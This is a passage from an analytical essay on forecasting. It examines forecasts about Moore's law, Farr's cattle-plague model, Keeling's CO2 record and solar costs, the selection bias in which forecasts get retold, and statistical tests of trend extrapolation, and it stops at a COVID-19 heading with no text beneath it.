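Forecasts of what would replace optics were also wrong. X-rays were expected to take over when features shrank to half a micron, but the masks proved extremely difficult to make. The industry then planned to use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 13 nanometers, as early as 2004, but IEEE Spectrum reports that chipmakers were still waiting for it in 2015. They had kept using 193-nanometer light by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing the finest patterns in two steps. Extreme ultraviolet eventually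 entered production. Both those who expected optics to fail and those who expected a quick replacement had underestimated how far engineers could refine the existing method.

Another expected limit was the thickness of the gate oxide, the insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode, or gate, and the silicon that carries the current. This layer has to become thinner as the transistor shrinks, and eventually electrons pass straight through it. Hutcheson (2023), in *Finding meaning in Gordon Moore's passing*, says that Moore warned in a 1993 paper that this limit would stop the industry at a quarter of a micron unless someone overcame it. Intel sold quarter-micron processors in 1997. The problem remained, and the slides for Moore (2003), in *No Exponential Is Forever*, include insulators with a high dielectric constant, which let the gate control the transistor just as strongly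 through a thicker layer that leaks less.

Moore also doubted that suppliers could make silicon wafers wider than 200 millimeters. A silicon crystal hangs from a small seed as it grows, so the strength of the seed limits the crystal's weight. A wider crystal would have to be much shorter and would yield fewer wafers. By the time of the Scientific American interview, suppliers were confident they could make 300-millimeter wafers, and Moore guessed that they had found another way to support the crystal.

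Cost looked like a more serious threat. Moore recalled that a typical production tool cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The cost of factories was rising much faster than the industry's revenue. Revenue could not keep growing at its past rate indefinitely, because the chip industry would then equal the entire world economy by the middle of the 21st century. Moore thought money would increasingly determine how fast the technology advanced.

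Intel was then spending $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion on two new factories, and many people took such sums as a sign that the end was close. Twenty-one years later, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson writes in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law* that factories cost ten times as much and that there is still no economic barrier. One reason is that each factory produced far more. In the 1970s only about 20 percent of chips worked, but by 2015, 80 to 90 percent did. Wafers became larger, and lithography tools cost 100 times as much as 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast. For decades, these gains kept the cost of a square centimeter of finished silicon roughly constant.

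| Date of forecast | Expected obstacle | Where it would bite | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | Blurring of light | about 1 micron | Optics printed 0.25 microns by 1997 |
| 1993 | Thin gate insulator | 0.25 microns | Passed in 1997; leakage returned later |
| 1995 | Limits of conventional optics | below 0.18 microns | Refined optics still in use in 2015 |
| 1995–96 | Factory cost | billion-dollar plants | Plants about ten times as expensive were built |
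| about 2004 | More defective chips | after 0.18 microns | Good yields five generations later |

Most of these forecasters correctly described the limits of a particular method, as Hubbert did when he counted only the oil that existing methods could produce. They went wrong when they treated those limits as the end of growth. Some of the warnings were conditional. Moore's 1993 paper identified a problem that engineers had to solve, and a later solution does not make such a warning wrong.

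### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted processors running at 30 gigahertz with 10 billion transistors by 2010. The predicted speed was a reasonable extrapolation. Intel's fastest Pentium II ran at 300 megahertz in 1997, and a Xeon processor reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, so speed doubled about every two years. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 30 gigahertz by the end of 2010. Instead, according to Semiconductor Engineering, ordinary commercial processors had not doubled the Xeon's speed by 2014.

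The earlier growth depended on a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster and uses less power. The power spent on switching is approximately:

P = C × V² × f

P is the power, C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. The table shows what happens when every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its length, which roughly halves the area of a transistor. All values are relative to the previous generation.

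| | Lower voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

The first column shows Dennard scaling, in which engineers can pack twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 43 percent faster without producing more heat. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit of area.

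In the early 2000s, transistors shrank below 100 nanometers and began to leak current even when switched off. Lowering the voltage further would have made them harder to switch off properly, so engineers had to make smaller cuts. If designers still raised the clock speed, heat per unit of area would double with each generation (second column). If they held the speed constant, the increase would be much smaller (third column), and they could partly offset it with better materials and modest voltage cuts.

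Manufacturers therefore kept adding transistors but began using them to build two, four or eight processors, called cores, on one chip. Brooks explains that this raises the total number of operations per second but does not speed up a simple program by the same amount, because the program cannot easily spread its work across several cores.

Falling voltages hid the damping in clock speeds, but engineers could see it coming in data on power. In the Scientific American interview, Moore calculated that two more generations of larger, faster chips would use 40 times as much power if nothing else changed, so a 10-watt chip would need 400 watts. He said that Intel had coped by lowering the voltage, but could lower it only so far. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the heat from each square centimeter of a processor with that of a nuclear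 reactor and a rocket nozzle. Gelsinger, also at Intel, made his forecast three years later.

Gelsinger was probably also too optimistic about the number of transistors, although the growth he forecast did come later, unlike most of the growth he forecast in clock speed. According to the Computer History Museum, Intel and AMD had processors with more than one billion transistors in 2010, and a later Nvidia chip had more than nine billion.

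### What counts as the end

By 1995 people used "Moore's law" for almost any quantity in the semiconductor industry that rose in a straight line on semilogarithmic paper, as Moore complained. Whether the law has ended depends on which quantity the term refers to.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | doubled about every 2 years, 1997–2004 | less than doubled, 2004–2014 |
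| Speed of a single core | 52% a year, 1986–2003 | 23% a year to 2011, then 7% to 2018 |
| Transistors per processor | doubled about every 2 years from the early 1970s | from over 1 billion in 2010 to 5–10 billion by 2017 |
| Transistors per unit of area | – | doubled about every 2.4 years, 2005–2015 |
| Cost per transistor | fell for decades | fell about 17% a year, 2005–2015 |

The single-core figures come from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, so they deserve some caution. Speed doubles in about 20 months at 52 percent annual growth, but takes ten years to double at 7 percent. Someone who bought computers to run one demanding program would have noticed the end of Moore's law well before 2018, even though transistor counts were still rising.

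Cost needs a separate forecast because, as the economist Kenneth Flamm notes, Moore's prediction about the number of components implies something about their cost only with further assumptions. According to Chris Mack, the lithographer who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, the cost of each square centimeter of finished silicon rose by about 10 percent a year in the decade to 2015, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 17.5 percent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). At that rate of shrinking, it would begin to rise only if the cost of silicon grew by more than 33 percent a year. Mack thought that 2015 might prove to be the turning point, because printing finer patterns required more and more steps. That would have required a sudden jump in silicon costs, a sharp slowdown in shrinking, or some of both.

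### Planning by the forecast

Brooks describes how chipmakers used Moore's law as a timetable. Each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, and every manufacturer knew when customers would expect the next one. Computer designers could plan a machine a couple of years ahead because they knew roughly what memory and processors they could buy by then. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, thought it worked because people make the enormous effort required only if they believe it will succeed. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel, said in 2002 that the company did not accept growing complexity as an excuse for falling behind.

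Such a forecast can help make itself true, unlike a warning about an epidemic that prompts people to prevent it. But planning explains only part of the law's success. Moore did not think anyone was basing business plans on his 1975 forecast, so planning can hardly account for the early growth. A shared timetable can also direct money and effort to a problem, but it can't guarantee a solution by the chosen date. Firms missed other targets that they had planned for just as seriously. Intel had every reason to build a 30-gigahertz processor, and the industry had scheduled extreme ultraviolet lithography for 2004.

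Competition also kept firms on schedule. In the early 1980s most American manufacturers were late with 64-kilobit memory chips. Previously, such delays would have held back the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies released theirs almost two years earlier by improving their existing designs, and they took over the market.

Firms also adjusted the timetable to match what they could achieve, which made it look accurate whatever the results. Brooks notes that the industry agreed on when to slow it down a little.

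### A law with several versions

The law owes its reputation for accuracy partly to such revisions. Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the number of components that gave the lowest cost. His 1975 graph showed the most complex chips available, and later versions followed memory chips, processors or computing speed. The 1975 graph had no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that few products of those years had come close to the complexity that manufacturers could achieve. Omitting them was reasonable in a graph of what was possible, but other writers reprinted it as if it showed chips in general, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

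The doubling time changed too. According to The Chip Letter, Moore attributed the popular figure of 18 months to Dave House, an Intel colleague who had combined the growth in the number of transistors with their increasing speed to predict computer performance. The density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Over twenty years, these small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in total growth.

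| Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 18 months (popular version) | about 10,000-fold |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | about 1,000-fold |
| 26 months (memory density) | about 600-fold |

Someone who chooses among these versions after seeing the data will find one that fits. Moore's own forecasts still have value because he published both in advance, with numbers and dates, and the first was wrong by only a factor of two after a roughly 500-fold increase. Exponential growth that lasts for decades is remarkable whatever its exact rate. In 1995 Moore found that the contribution from finer lines had stayed on almost the same exponential curve for 35 years.

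### Disagreement since 2015

In about 2017, Brooks declared Moore's law over because transistors were approaching the size of atoms. He expected chips with 5-nanometer features, about 20 silicon atoms wide, by around 2021. Twelve years before Brooks's declaration, *A Law of Continuing Returns* in the Los Angeles Times had reported that overheating and leakage would become insurmountable below 5 nanometers.

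The industry's names for its chips make these forecasts hard to test. Names such as "5 nanometers" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but they have not matched physical dimensions for about two decades. On the 5-nanometer chips in preparation in 2020, neighboring gates were 48 nanometers apart and neighboring metal lines were 36 nanometers apart. Manufacturers could therefore use smaller numbers in chip names without reaching the physical limit that people had warned about.

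In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Moore's law dead. The same month Gelsinger, by then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". Hutcheson objects that Huang arbitrarily applied the law only to conventional processors, whose growth in density had peaked long before, while promoting the continued doubling of density in Nvidia's own graphics chips. Brooks thinks that counting graphics chips and multiple cores changes the definition too much, since they speed up only some kinds of work. Both executives had products to promote. Hutcheson also has a stake, because he worries that talk of the law's death discourages talented young people from joining the industry.

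Their disagreement is mostly about definitions, but The Chip Letter also raises a question of cost, which better definitions would not settle. In late 2023 the Dutch company ASML shipped Intel the first of a new type of lithography machine, at a reported price of $275 million, more than 20 times the price that had worried Moore in 1995. Manufacturers can afford such machines only if sales keep growing. Even if the newest process gives the lowest cost per transistor, a chip with billions more transistors may cost more than most customers will pay. Apple could accept higher prices because it put the newest chips in its most expensive phones.

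## Successful forecasts from short series and the selection of cautionary tales

Moore predicted ten doublings from the three he had observed, and was off by only one. Other forecasters have done well with little data. In 1866 William Farr used four counts to forecast that a cattle plague in Britain would soon subside, and it did. In 1960 Charles David Keeling reported a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from about two years of measurements, and the rise has continued since. Solar power grew cheaper roughly in line with its past trend, and much faster than official forecasters expected.

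### Farr's forecast of the cattle plague

Rinderpest, a viral disease that kills most of the cattle it infects, broke out in London in June 1865. According to Hall's *The Cattle Plague of 1865*, official returns counted 73,549 infected animals by the end of the year, which people later considered a gross underestimate. Cases nearly doubled every four weeks. On January 13, 1866, The Spectator reported that the weekly count had risen from 7,693 to 9,120, a rate that would also nearly double the count in four weeks.

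A member of Parliament claimed that the exponential growth would continue. Farr disagreed in a letter of February 1866. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* counts Farr's method among the earliest mathematical models of epidemics. Farr added up the new cases in four-week periods and got 9,597, 18,817, 33,835 and 47,191. New cases were still rising, but by a smaller factor each time, first 1.96, then 1.80, then 1.39.

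Farr's second ratios were 0.917 and 0.776, so growth was slowing at an increasing rate. He took the ratio between them, 0.846, and assumed that this third ratio would stay constant, whereas Bregman and Langmuir later assumed a constant second ratio for AIDS. Farr's next second ratio is then 0.776 × 0.846 = 0.656, and the next first ratio is 1.39 × 0.656, or about 0.915. This gives 43,182 cases for the following four weeks, and repeating the steps gives the rest of the forecast.

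The table compares weekly averages from Farr's forecast with single weeks from the official returns that Hall reprints. It also shows what Farr would have forecast by keeping the second ratio at its latest value.

| Four weeks ending | Farr's forecast | Farr, per week | Constant second ratio, per week | Reported in one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 43,182 | 10,800 | 12,800 | 17,875 (to February 23) |
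| March 24 | 21,927 | 5,500 | 10,700 | 9,388 (to March 23) |
| April 21 | 5,226 | 1,300 | 7,000 | 4,963 (to April 20) |
| June 16 | 16 | 4 | 1,400 | 679 (to June 22) |

Farr was right that the epidemic would subside within months, but he put the peak too early and made the decline too steep. He forecast that cases would already be falling in February, but the weekly count that month was about 50 percent above the January average. One week in April brought almost as many cases as he had forecast for four weeks. Britain was not free of the disease until September 1867.

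Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016), in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model*, say that the projection proved correct. This is fair for the claim that growth would soon end, which was what mattered in the debate, but not for the projected numbers.

Farr could not check his formula against the four counts, because it has four adjustable numbers and so passes exactly through any four counts. The formula was also sensitive to small errors. If the January count had been 5 percent higher, the same calculation would have given 52,500 cases for the next four weeks instead of 43,182, and Farr would have had to forecast further growth. The version with a constant second ratio implies about 144,000 future cases, twice as many as his. Both versions predict that the epidemic would end, so that part of the forecast depended less on the choice of formula.

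Farr also thought that epidemics decline because the number of susceptible animals falls, deaths thin the herds, and the infection weakens each time it passes from one animal to another. Santillana and colleagues note that the last explanation does not fit current knowledge. Hall cites an estimate that the plague killed 420,000 of 6 million cattle, or 7 percent, so the first two cannot have mattered much nationally. They may have mattered in Cheshire, which lost between half and two-thirds of its cattle.

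Hall credits the decline to a law that Parliament passed the same month. It required the slaughter of all diseased cattle, compensated the owners, and severely restricted the movement and import of animals. Earlier orders had allowed inspectors to kill sick animals without compensation, so many owners hid the disease or sold their herds before reporting it. The slowdown in Farr's four counts came before the new law, but the law probably explains much of the later decline, so the outcome is not a clean test of his method.

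Santillana and colleagues offer a partial defense. They show that a bell curve with a constant second ratio matches an epidemic in which control improves by the same proportion with each generation of infections. If people usually respond to epidemics this way, the curve already includes their response. Farr's 1866 forecast, however, assumed a constant third ratio, and the slaughter law was an abrupt change. The argument also helps explain why a bell curve can fail when control does not keep improving. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* plots the forecast from Farr's law beside diagnoses through 2003, long after the predicted end of the epidemic.

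### Keeling's carbon dioxide record

Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide at the South Pole in 1957 and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1960), he reported that the level at the South Pole was rising by about 1.3 parts per million (ppm) a year. He had dozens of readings, but because they covered only two years, he could make hardly more than one comparison between one whole year and the next. At Mauna Loa the level rises and falls by about 6 ppm every year as northern plants grow and decay, so he had to compare the same months in different years to see the trend.

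Besides these readings, Keeling knew that people were burning enough coal, oil and gas to raise the level by about 1.4 ppm a year if all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. His measurement closely matched this figure partly by coincidence, because the oceans and land plants absorb about half of these emissions. But fuel burning was the right explanation, and it gave a strong reason to expect the rise to continue, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, even if emissions stop growing.

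The early series was a poor guide to how fast carbon dioxide would rise. The annual average at Mauna Loa went from 316.0 ppm in 1959 to 319.6 in 1964. A straight line through those two values gives 346 ppm for 2000 and 363 for 2024, but the actual averages were about 370 and 425. The actual rise between 1959 and 2024 was more than twice what the line predicts, because emissions grew.

The geochemist Wallace Broecker got closer in 1975 by modeling fuel use, the cause of the rise in carbon dioxide. In his paper *Climatic Change*, he assumed that fuel use would grow by 3 percent a year and that half of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air. He forecast 373 ppm for 2000 and 403 for 2010. The actual levels were about 370 and 390, so he overestimated the rise from 1975 by about 9 percent for 2000 and 22 percent for 2010. His assumption about fuel use was the weak part because it extrapolated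 a past growth rate.

### Solar costs and official forecasts

The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time cumulative production has doubled. This pattern is called Swanson's law, after Richard Swanson, the founder of the solar manufacturer SunPower. Price records go back to the 1970s, so by 2010 a forecaster had more than thirty yearly values, far more than Farr or Keeling had.

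*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of the energy system and the economy that governments and climate researchers use. The table converts the projected annual rates into totals for the decade. The row for Swanson's law is based on a little more than four doublings of the world's solar capacity, which is roughly how much it grew.

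| Forecast or outcome | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit on all the projections | 6% | 46% |
| Swanson's law, with actual growth in capacity | about 9% | about 60% |
| Actual cost | 15% | 80% |

Swanson's law did better than any of the projections, but its estimate of costs was still twice the actual figure. The comparison also favors the law because it uses the actual growth in capacity, which nobody knew in 2010, and applies a rule for modules to whole systems, which include wiring, inverters and labor.

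Forecasts of capacity were too low as well. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The forecast implied growth of about 12 percent a year, but capacity grew by about 40 percent a year.

Learning and larger factories explain why costs fall as production grows, but neither determines a rate of 20 percent. The total doubled so often partly because governments subsidized solar power and Chinese manufacturers expanded quickly. This forecast therefore relied more on the data series than Keeling's did, and a few years of data could easily have misled an analyst. From about 2004 to 2008, a shortage of purified silicon stopped module prices from falling, and a trend fitted to those years would have shown no progress.

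Official expectations for solar power were once too optimistic. In the 1970s the U.S. government set a goal of modules at 50 cents a watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars, but in 1986 they still cost several dollars a watt. People who cite solar power as proof that official forecasts are too cautious seldom mention this goal.

The 2,905 projections are also weaker evidence than 2,905 independent forecasts would be, because many come from the same models, run with different policies, and share assumptions about technology. They show that one group of forecasters made the same mistake repeatedly.

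### How retelling distorts the record

Selection bias arises when the cases someone examines were picked for a reason connected with their outcome. Suppose 100 forecasters each extrapolate a trend, and 30 of them fail. Writers retell half of the failures, because a confident prediction that went badly wrong makes a good story, but only one in twenty of the successes.

| | Forecasts | Chance of being retold | Retold |
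|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Successes | 70 | 1 in 20 | 3.5 |
| All | 100 | – | 18.5 |

About 81 percent of the retold forecasts (15 out of 18.5) are failures. Someone who knows only these stories would conclude that extrapolation usually fails, although it succeeded in 70 percent of cases.

The odds of failure among retold cases equal the true odds multiplied by how many times likelier writers are to retell a failure than a success. Here the true odds are 30 to 70 and writers are ten times as likely to retell a failure, so the odds among retold cases are 300 to 70. With the same preference, a true failure rate of 10 percent would look like 53 percent, and a true rate of 50 percent would look like 91 percent.

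A reader who knew how much more often failed forecasts are retold than successful ones could work out the true failure rate, but nobody records the forecasts that go unmentioned. Reading more stories doesn't help, because a thousand retold forecasts would only give a more precise estimate of the 81 percent failure rate among them, which is still far from the true rate of 30 percent.

### Why lasting trends become laws

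There is also a selection bias toward successful trends. People name a trend after it has lasted, as with Moore's law, Swanson's law and the Keeling curve. Trends that ended after a few years seldom get a name, so anyone who looks up famous trends will find mostly durable ones.

Suppose engineers start tracking 1,000 exponential trends, and each trend has a 10 percent chance of ending in any year. After thirty years, about 42 are left (1,000 × 0.9³⁰). Textbooks describe these 42 as laws, with graphs that show three decades of steady growth. But each still has a 10 percent chance of ending in the next year, and a new trend has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting as long as they have.

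In practice, some trends probably have firmer causes than others, so a trend's survival is some evidence that it will continue. If half the trends had a 5 percent yearly risk of ending and the other half had a 20 percent risk, about 85 percent of those that lasted ten years would belong to the safer group. A long record is therefore a reason to trust that particular trend, but not a new one that merely looks similar, because the new one has not yet lasted as long.

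Both biases can affect the same episode. In 1866 the member of Parliament forecast that the cattle plague would keep growing, and Farr forecast that it would decline. Epidemiologists named a law after Farr, and the other forecast is remembered mainly as the claim he refuted. If the plague had kept spreading until summer, Farr's letter would probably be an obscure example of false reassurance.

### How the scoring date changes the verdict

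Whether a forecast counts as a success can depend on when someone checks it. Pearl and Reed's population curve looked excellent in 1950 but poor by 1970. Hubbert's forecast of American oil production looked right from the 1970 peak until 2018, when production passed that peak.

Some people judge a forecast before the period it covers has ended. The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney, in London, wrote in his report for 1865 that deaths from the cattle plague had "almost precisely corresponded" with Farr's curve. He was writing before June 1866, while the outbreak continued, so he could not know how slowly it would decline.

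Keeling's first estimate of the growth in atmospheric CO2 gives an accurate forecast for 2000 but not for 1980 or 2024. Adding his South Pole rate of 1.3 ppm a year to the Mauna Loa average for 1959 gives 343 ppm for 1980, more than 4 ppm too high. It gives 369 ppm for 2000, which is almost exactly right, and about 400 ppm for 2024, which is 24 ppm too low. The true rate was lower than 1.3 ppm a year at first and higher later, and the two errors had canceled out by 2000.

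Whether a forecast of solar capacity looks right also depends on the year in which it is checked. Someone who rejected the IEA's forecast in 2009 and assumed growth of 40 percent a year would have been right about 2016. The same assumption gives more than 2,500 gigawatts for 2023, when the world had roughly 1,500, and about 27,000 for 2030.

A forecaster can prevent some of these disputes by stating in advance what quantity the forecast covers, when to check it and how large an error would count as failure. Few of the famous forecasters did all three. For a curve that covers many years, reporting the error at each number of years ahead is more informative than giving a single verdict.

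### What a case history can establish

One well-documented success, Farr's letter, is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can foresee the end of an epidemic from four counts taken while cases are still rising. Bregman and Langmuir's article shows that even six counts don't guarantee a correct forecast.

A detailed case can also show how an error came about, if the data and method survive. Anyone can repeat Farr's calculation, change one count by 5 percent, and see how the forecast changes. For AIDS, the bell curve and the cubic curve agreed through 1986 and then diverged, so the choice of formula mattered. These findings don't depend on how often similar errors occur, and forecasters can use them to decide what to check.

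It is often harder to explain why a forecast succeeded than why one failed. Farr forecast a decline, Parliament ordered the slaughter of sick cattle, and the decline followed. Without a similar country that did not change its law, we cannot tell from the records how much of the decline would have happened without the slaughter.

A case history cannot show how often an error occurs, because that depends on how many similar forecasts people made, including the forgotten ones. Adding Farr, Keeling and solar power to a list of failures does not make it a fair sample, because people remember these successes for their outcomes too. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher has to choose the series by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then score every forecast.

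## Tests on large collections of series

Several research groups have scored forecasting methods on dozens, thousands or millions of forecasts of technology costs, business and economic data, and COVID-19 cases and deaths. Their tests show that extending a recent trend often works well over a short period, and how quickly the errors grow after that. None of the collections is a perfectly fair sample, but the COVID-19 forecasts come closest because teams submitted them before anyone knew the outcome.

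### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar panels 20 percent above its trend, the model's forecasts stay 20 percent above the old line, while an ordinary trend fit forecasts a return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short forecasts.

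To make a forecast, they averaged the last m yearly changes and extended this average from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds an error whose variance is proportional to the number of years ahead, τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, which adds a term proportional to τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore proportional to:

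τ + τ²/m

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 50 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 | 28 |

For a forecast five years ahead, having 50 past changes instead of 5 reduces the squared error from 10 to 5.5, so the typical error falls by only about a quarter. For a forecast twenty years ahead, it falls by almost half. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the record extends back, most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

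A forecaster with a short record also has a poor estimate of the size of the yearly shocks. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors relative to that estimate, they multiply their formula for the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only 4 percent when m is 50.

The hindcast used cost series for 53 technologies, chosen from 66 because their costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in a series, it estimated the drift from the latest five changes and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

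The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so shocks reinforce each other. They set the strength of this correlation at 0.63 to match the observed errors, well above the average of about 0.25 from the individual series. The test therefore gives stronger support to the formula for error growth than to the explanation for the size of the errors.

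Longer records gave better forecasts. As m rose from 4 to 16, errors shrank about as much as expected if each technology's drift stayed constant. Some series contained regime changes, but these were not large or frequent enough to make the trends useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few series are long enough to test this.

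Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40 percent a year, with typical shocks of 24 percent, while the cost of American milk fell by 2 percent a year, with shocks of about 2 percent.

The transistor figure allows a rough check of Moore's 1965 forecast, which extrapolated three yearly changes ten years ahead. If the number of components on a chip fluctuated as much as the cost of a transistor, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of five. Moore's forecast was off by a factor of two, which is better than average but could easily have been luck.

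Farmer and Lafond also applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. Based on 33 past price changes, their model implies a median of about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars, and a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. Although prices had fallen steadily for three decades, the model gives about a 5 percent chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

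### Time or cumulative production

Trend forecasters also disagree about what to put on the horizontal axis. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, reports wide use of both exponential curves, which follow time, and experience curves, which follow cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such formulas on 62 technologies.

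"Moore's law" here means that a cost falls by a constant percentage a year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, ties cost to doublings of cumulative production. Swanson's law is a special case of it. The other formulas use yearly production, cumulative production up to the previous year, or two factors together.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

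The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 7 percent a year and cumulative production doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 20 percent with each doubling, so both laws describe the data equally well and give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 13 percent a year, but Moore's law would still predict 7 percent. The database had too few such cases to show which law is right.

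Like the solar comparison, the hindcasts used actual later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production, so Wright's law may lose its small advantage in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws' errors usually had the same direction and a similar size, so using both gives little protection against a large mistake.

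### Tests of S-curves

The costs in these studies were mostly still falling when the data ended, so we can learn little from the results about how well anyone can predict where growth will stop. Researchers have studied such predictions with S-curves, using real sales data and simulations.

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, by Van den Bulte and Lilien, examines three patterns. It reports that fitted ceilings tend to lie close to the last observed total, that the estimated strength of imitation among buyers tends to fall as analysts add later data, and that this estimate falls as the estimated ceiling rises. The patterns are connected because a curve with too low a ceiling flattens too early. To match the same sales, it has to rise faster beforehand, and in the Bass model stronger imitation produces this faster rise. A company could conclude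 that its product is spreading quickly by word of mouth through a small market when it is spreading more slowly through a large one.

These errors can also go the other way. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to be high for products whose bell curve of new buyers has a long right tail. For these products, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimated strength of imitation rose as data accumulated. Early in a product's life, a forecaster may not know whether its curve will have this tail.

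In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in the simplest case, in which the true curve is logistic. They used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to tabulate the uncertainty of the fitted ceiling by how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover. Their general rule of thumb requires data that cover at least half of the curve, with each value known to better than 10 percent, so it does not apply to forecasts made from an early segment.

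The simulations also leave out the risk that the true curve is not logistic. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves to historical data over 22 years. Comparing the forecasts from those fits with later data would test logistic forecasting better than any simulation.

Choosing the right curve is difficult even when one of the candidates is correct. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam sorted 29 formulas for the spread of technologies into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. On simulated data, they identified the right class more easily than the best formula. Even the class is hard to identify from an early segment, because the segment ends before the inflection point, and the choice can greatly change the estimated ceiling, as it did for the American population.

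Meade and Islam therefore proposed combining the forecasts of several models. Clemen had already reviewed many studies of this idea in *Combining forecasts* (1989). He concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods, such as averaging, often do about as well as complicated ones.

### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organized competitions in which participants forecast the withheld final part of many series. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. The third, in 2000, used 3,003, and the fourth, in 2018, used 100,000. In the early competitions, complicated statistical methods did not forecast better on average than simple ones.

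One simple method that did well was the damped trend, in which growth continues but slows a little with each step. The forecast for h steps ahead is:

latest level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here b is the latest trend per step and φ is a number slightly below 1. If sales are rising by 10 units a year, a straight trend adds 50 units in five years and 200 in twenty. With φ = 0.9, the damped trend adds 37 units in five years and 79 in twenty, and never more than 90. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie tested damping on the series from the first competition and found that it improved accuracy, particularly at longer horizons.

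A damped trend levels off over time. Forecasters use it as a hedge, based on experience with many series, and do not claim to have found a ceiling. The slowdown depends only on how far ahead the forecast reaches, so it starts immediately even if the quantity is far below any physical limit. Farmer and Lafond found slightly slower progress at long horizons, which is consistent with this experience.

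Combinations of methods also did well in the 2018 competition, making up 12 of the 17 most accurate entries. But participants forecast yearly data only six years ahead and monthly data only 18 months ahead, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts several decades ahead.

### COVID-19 forecasts recorded in advance

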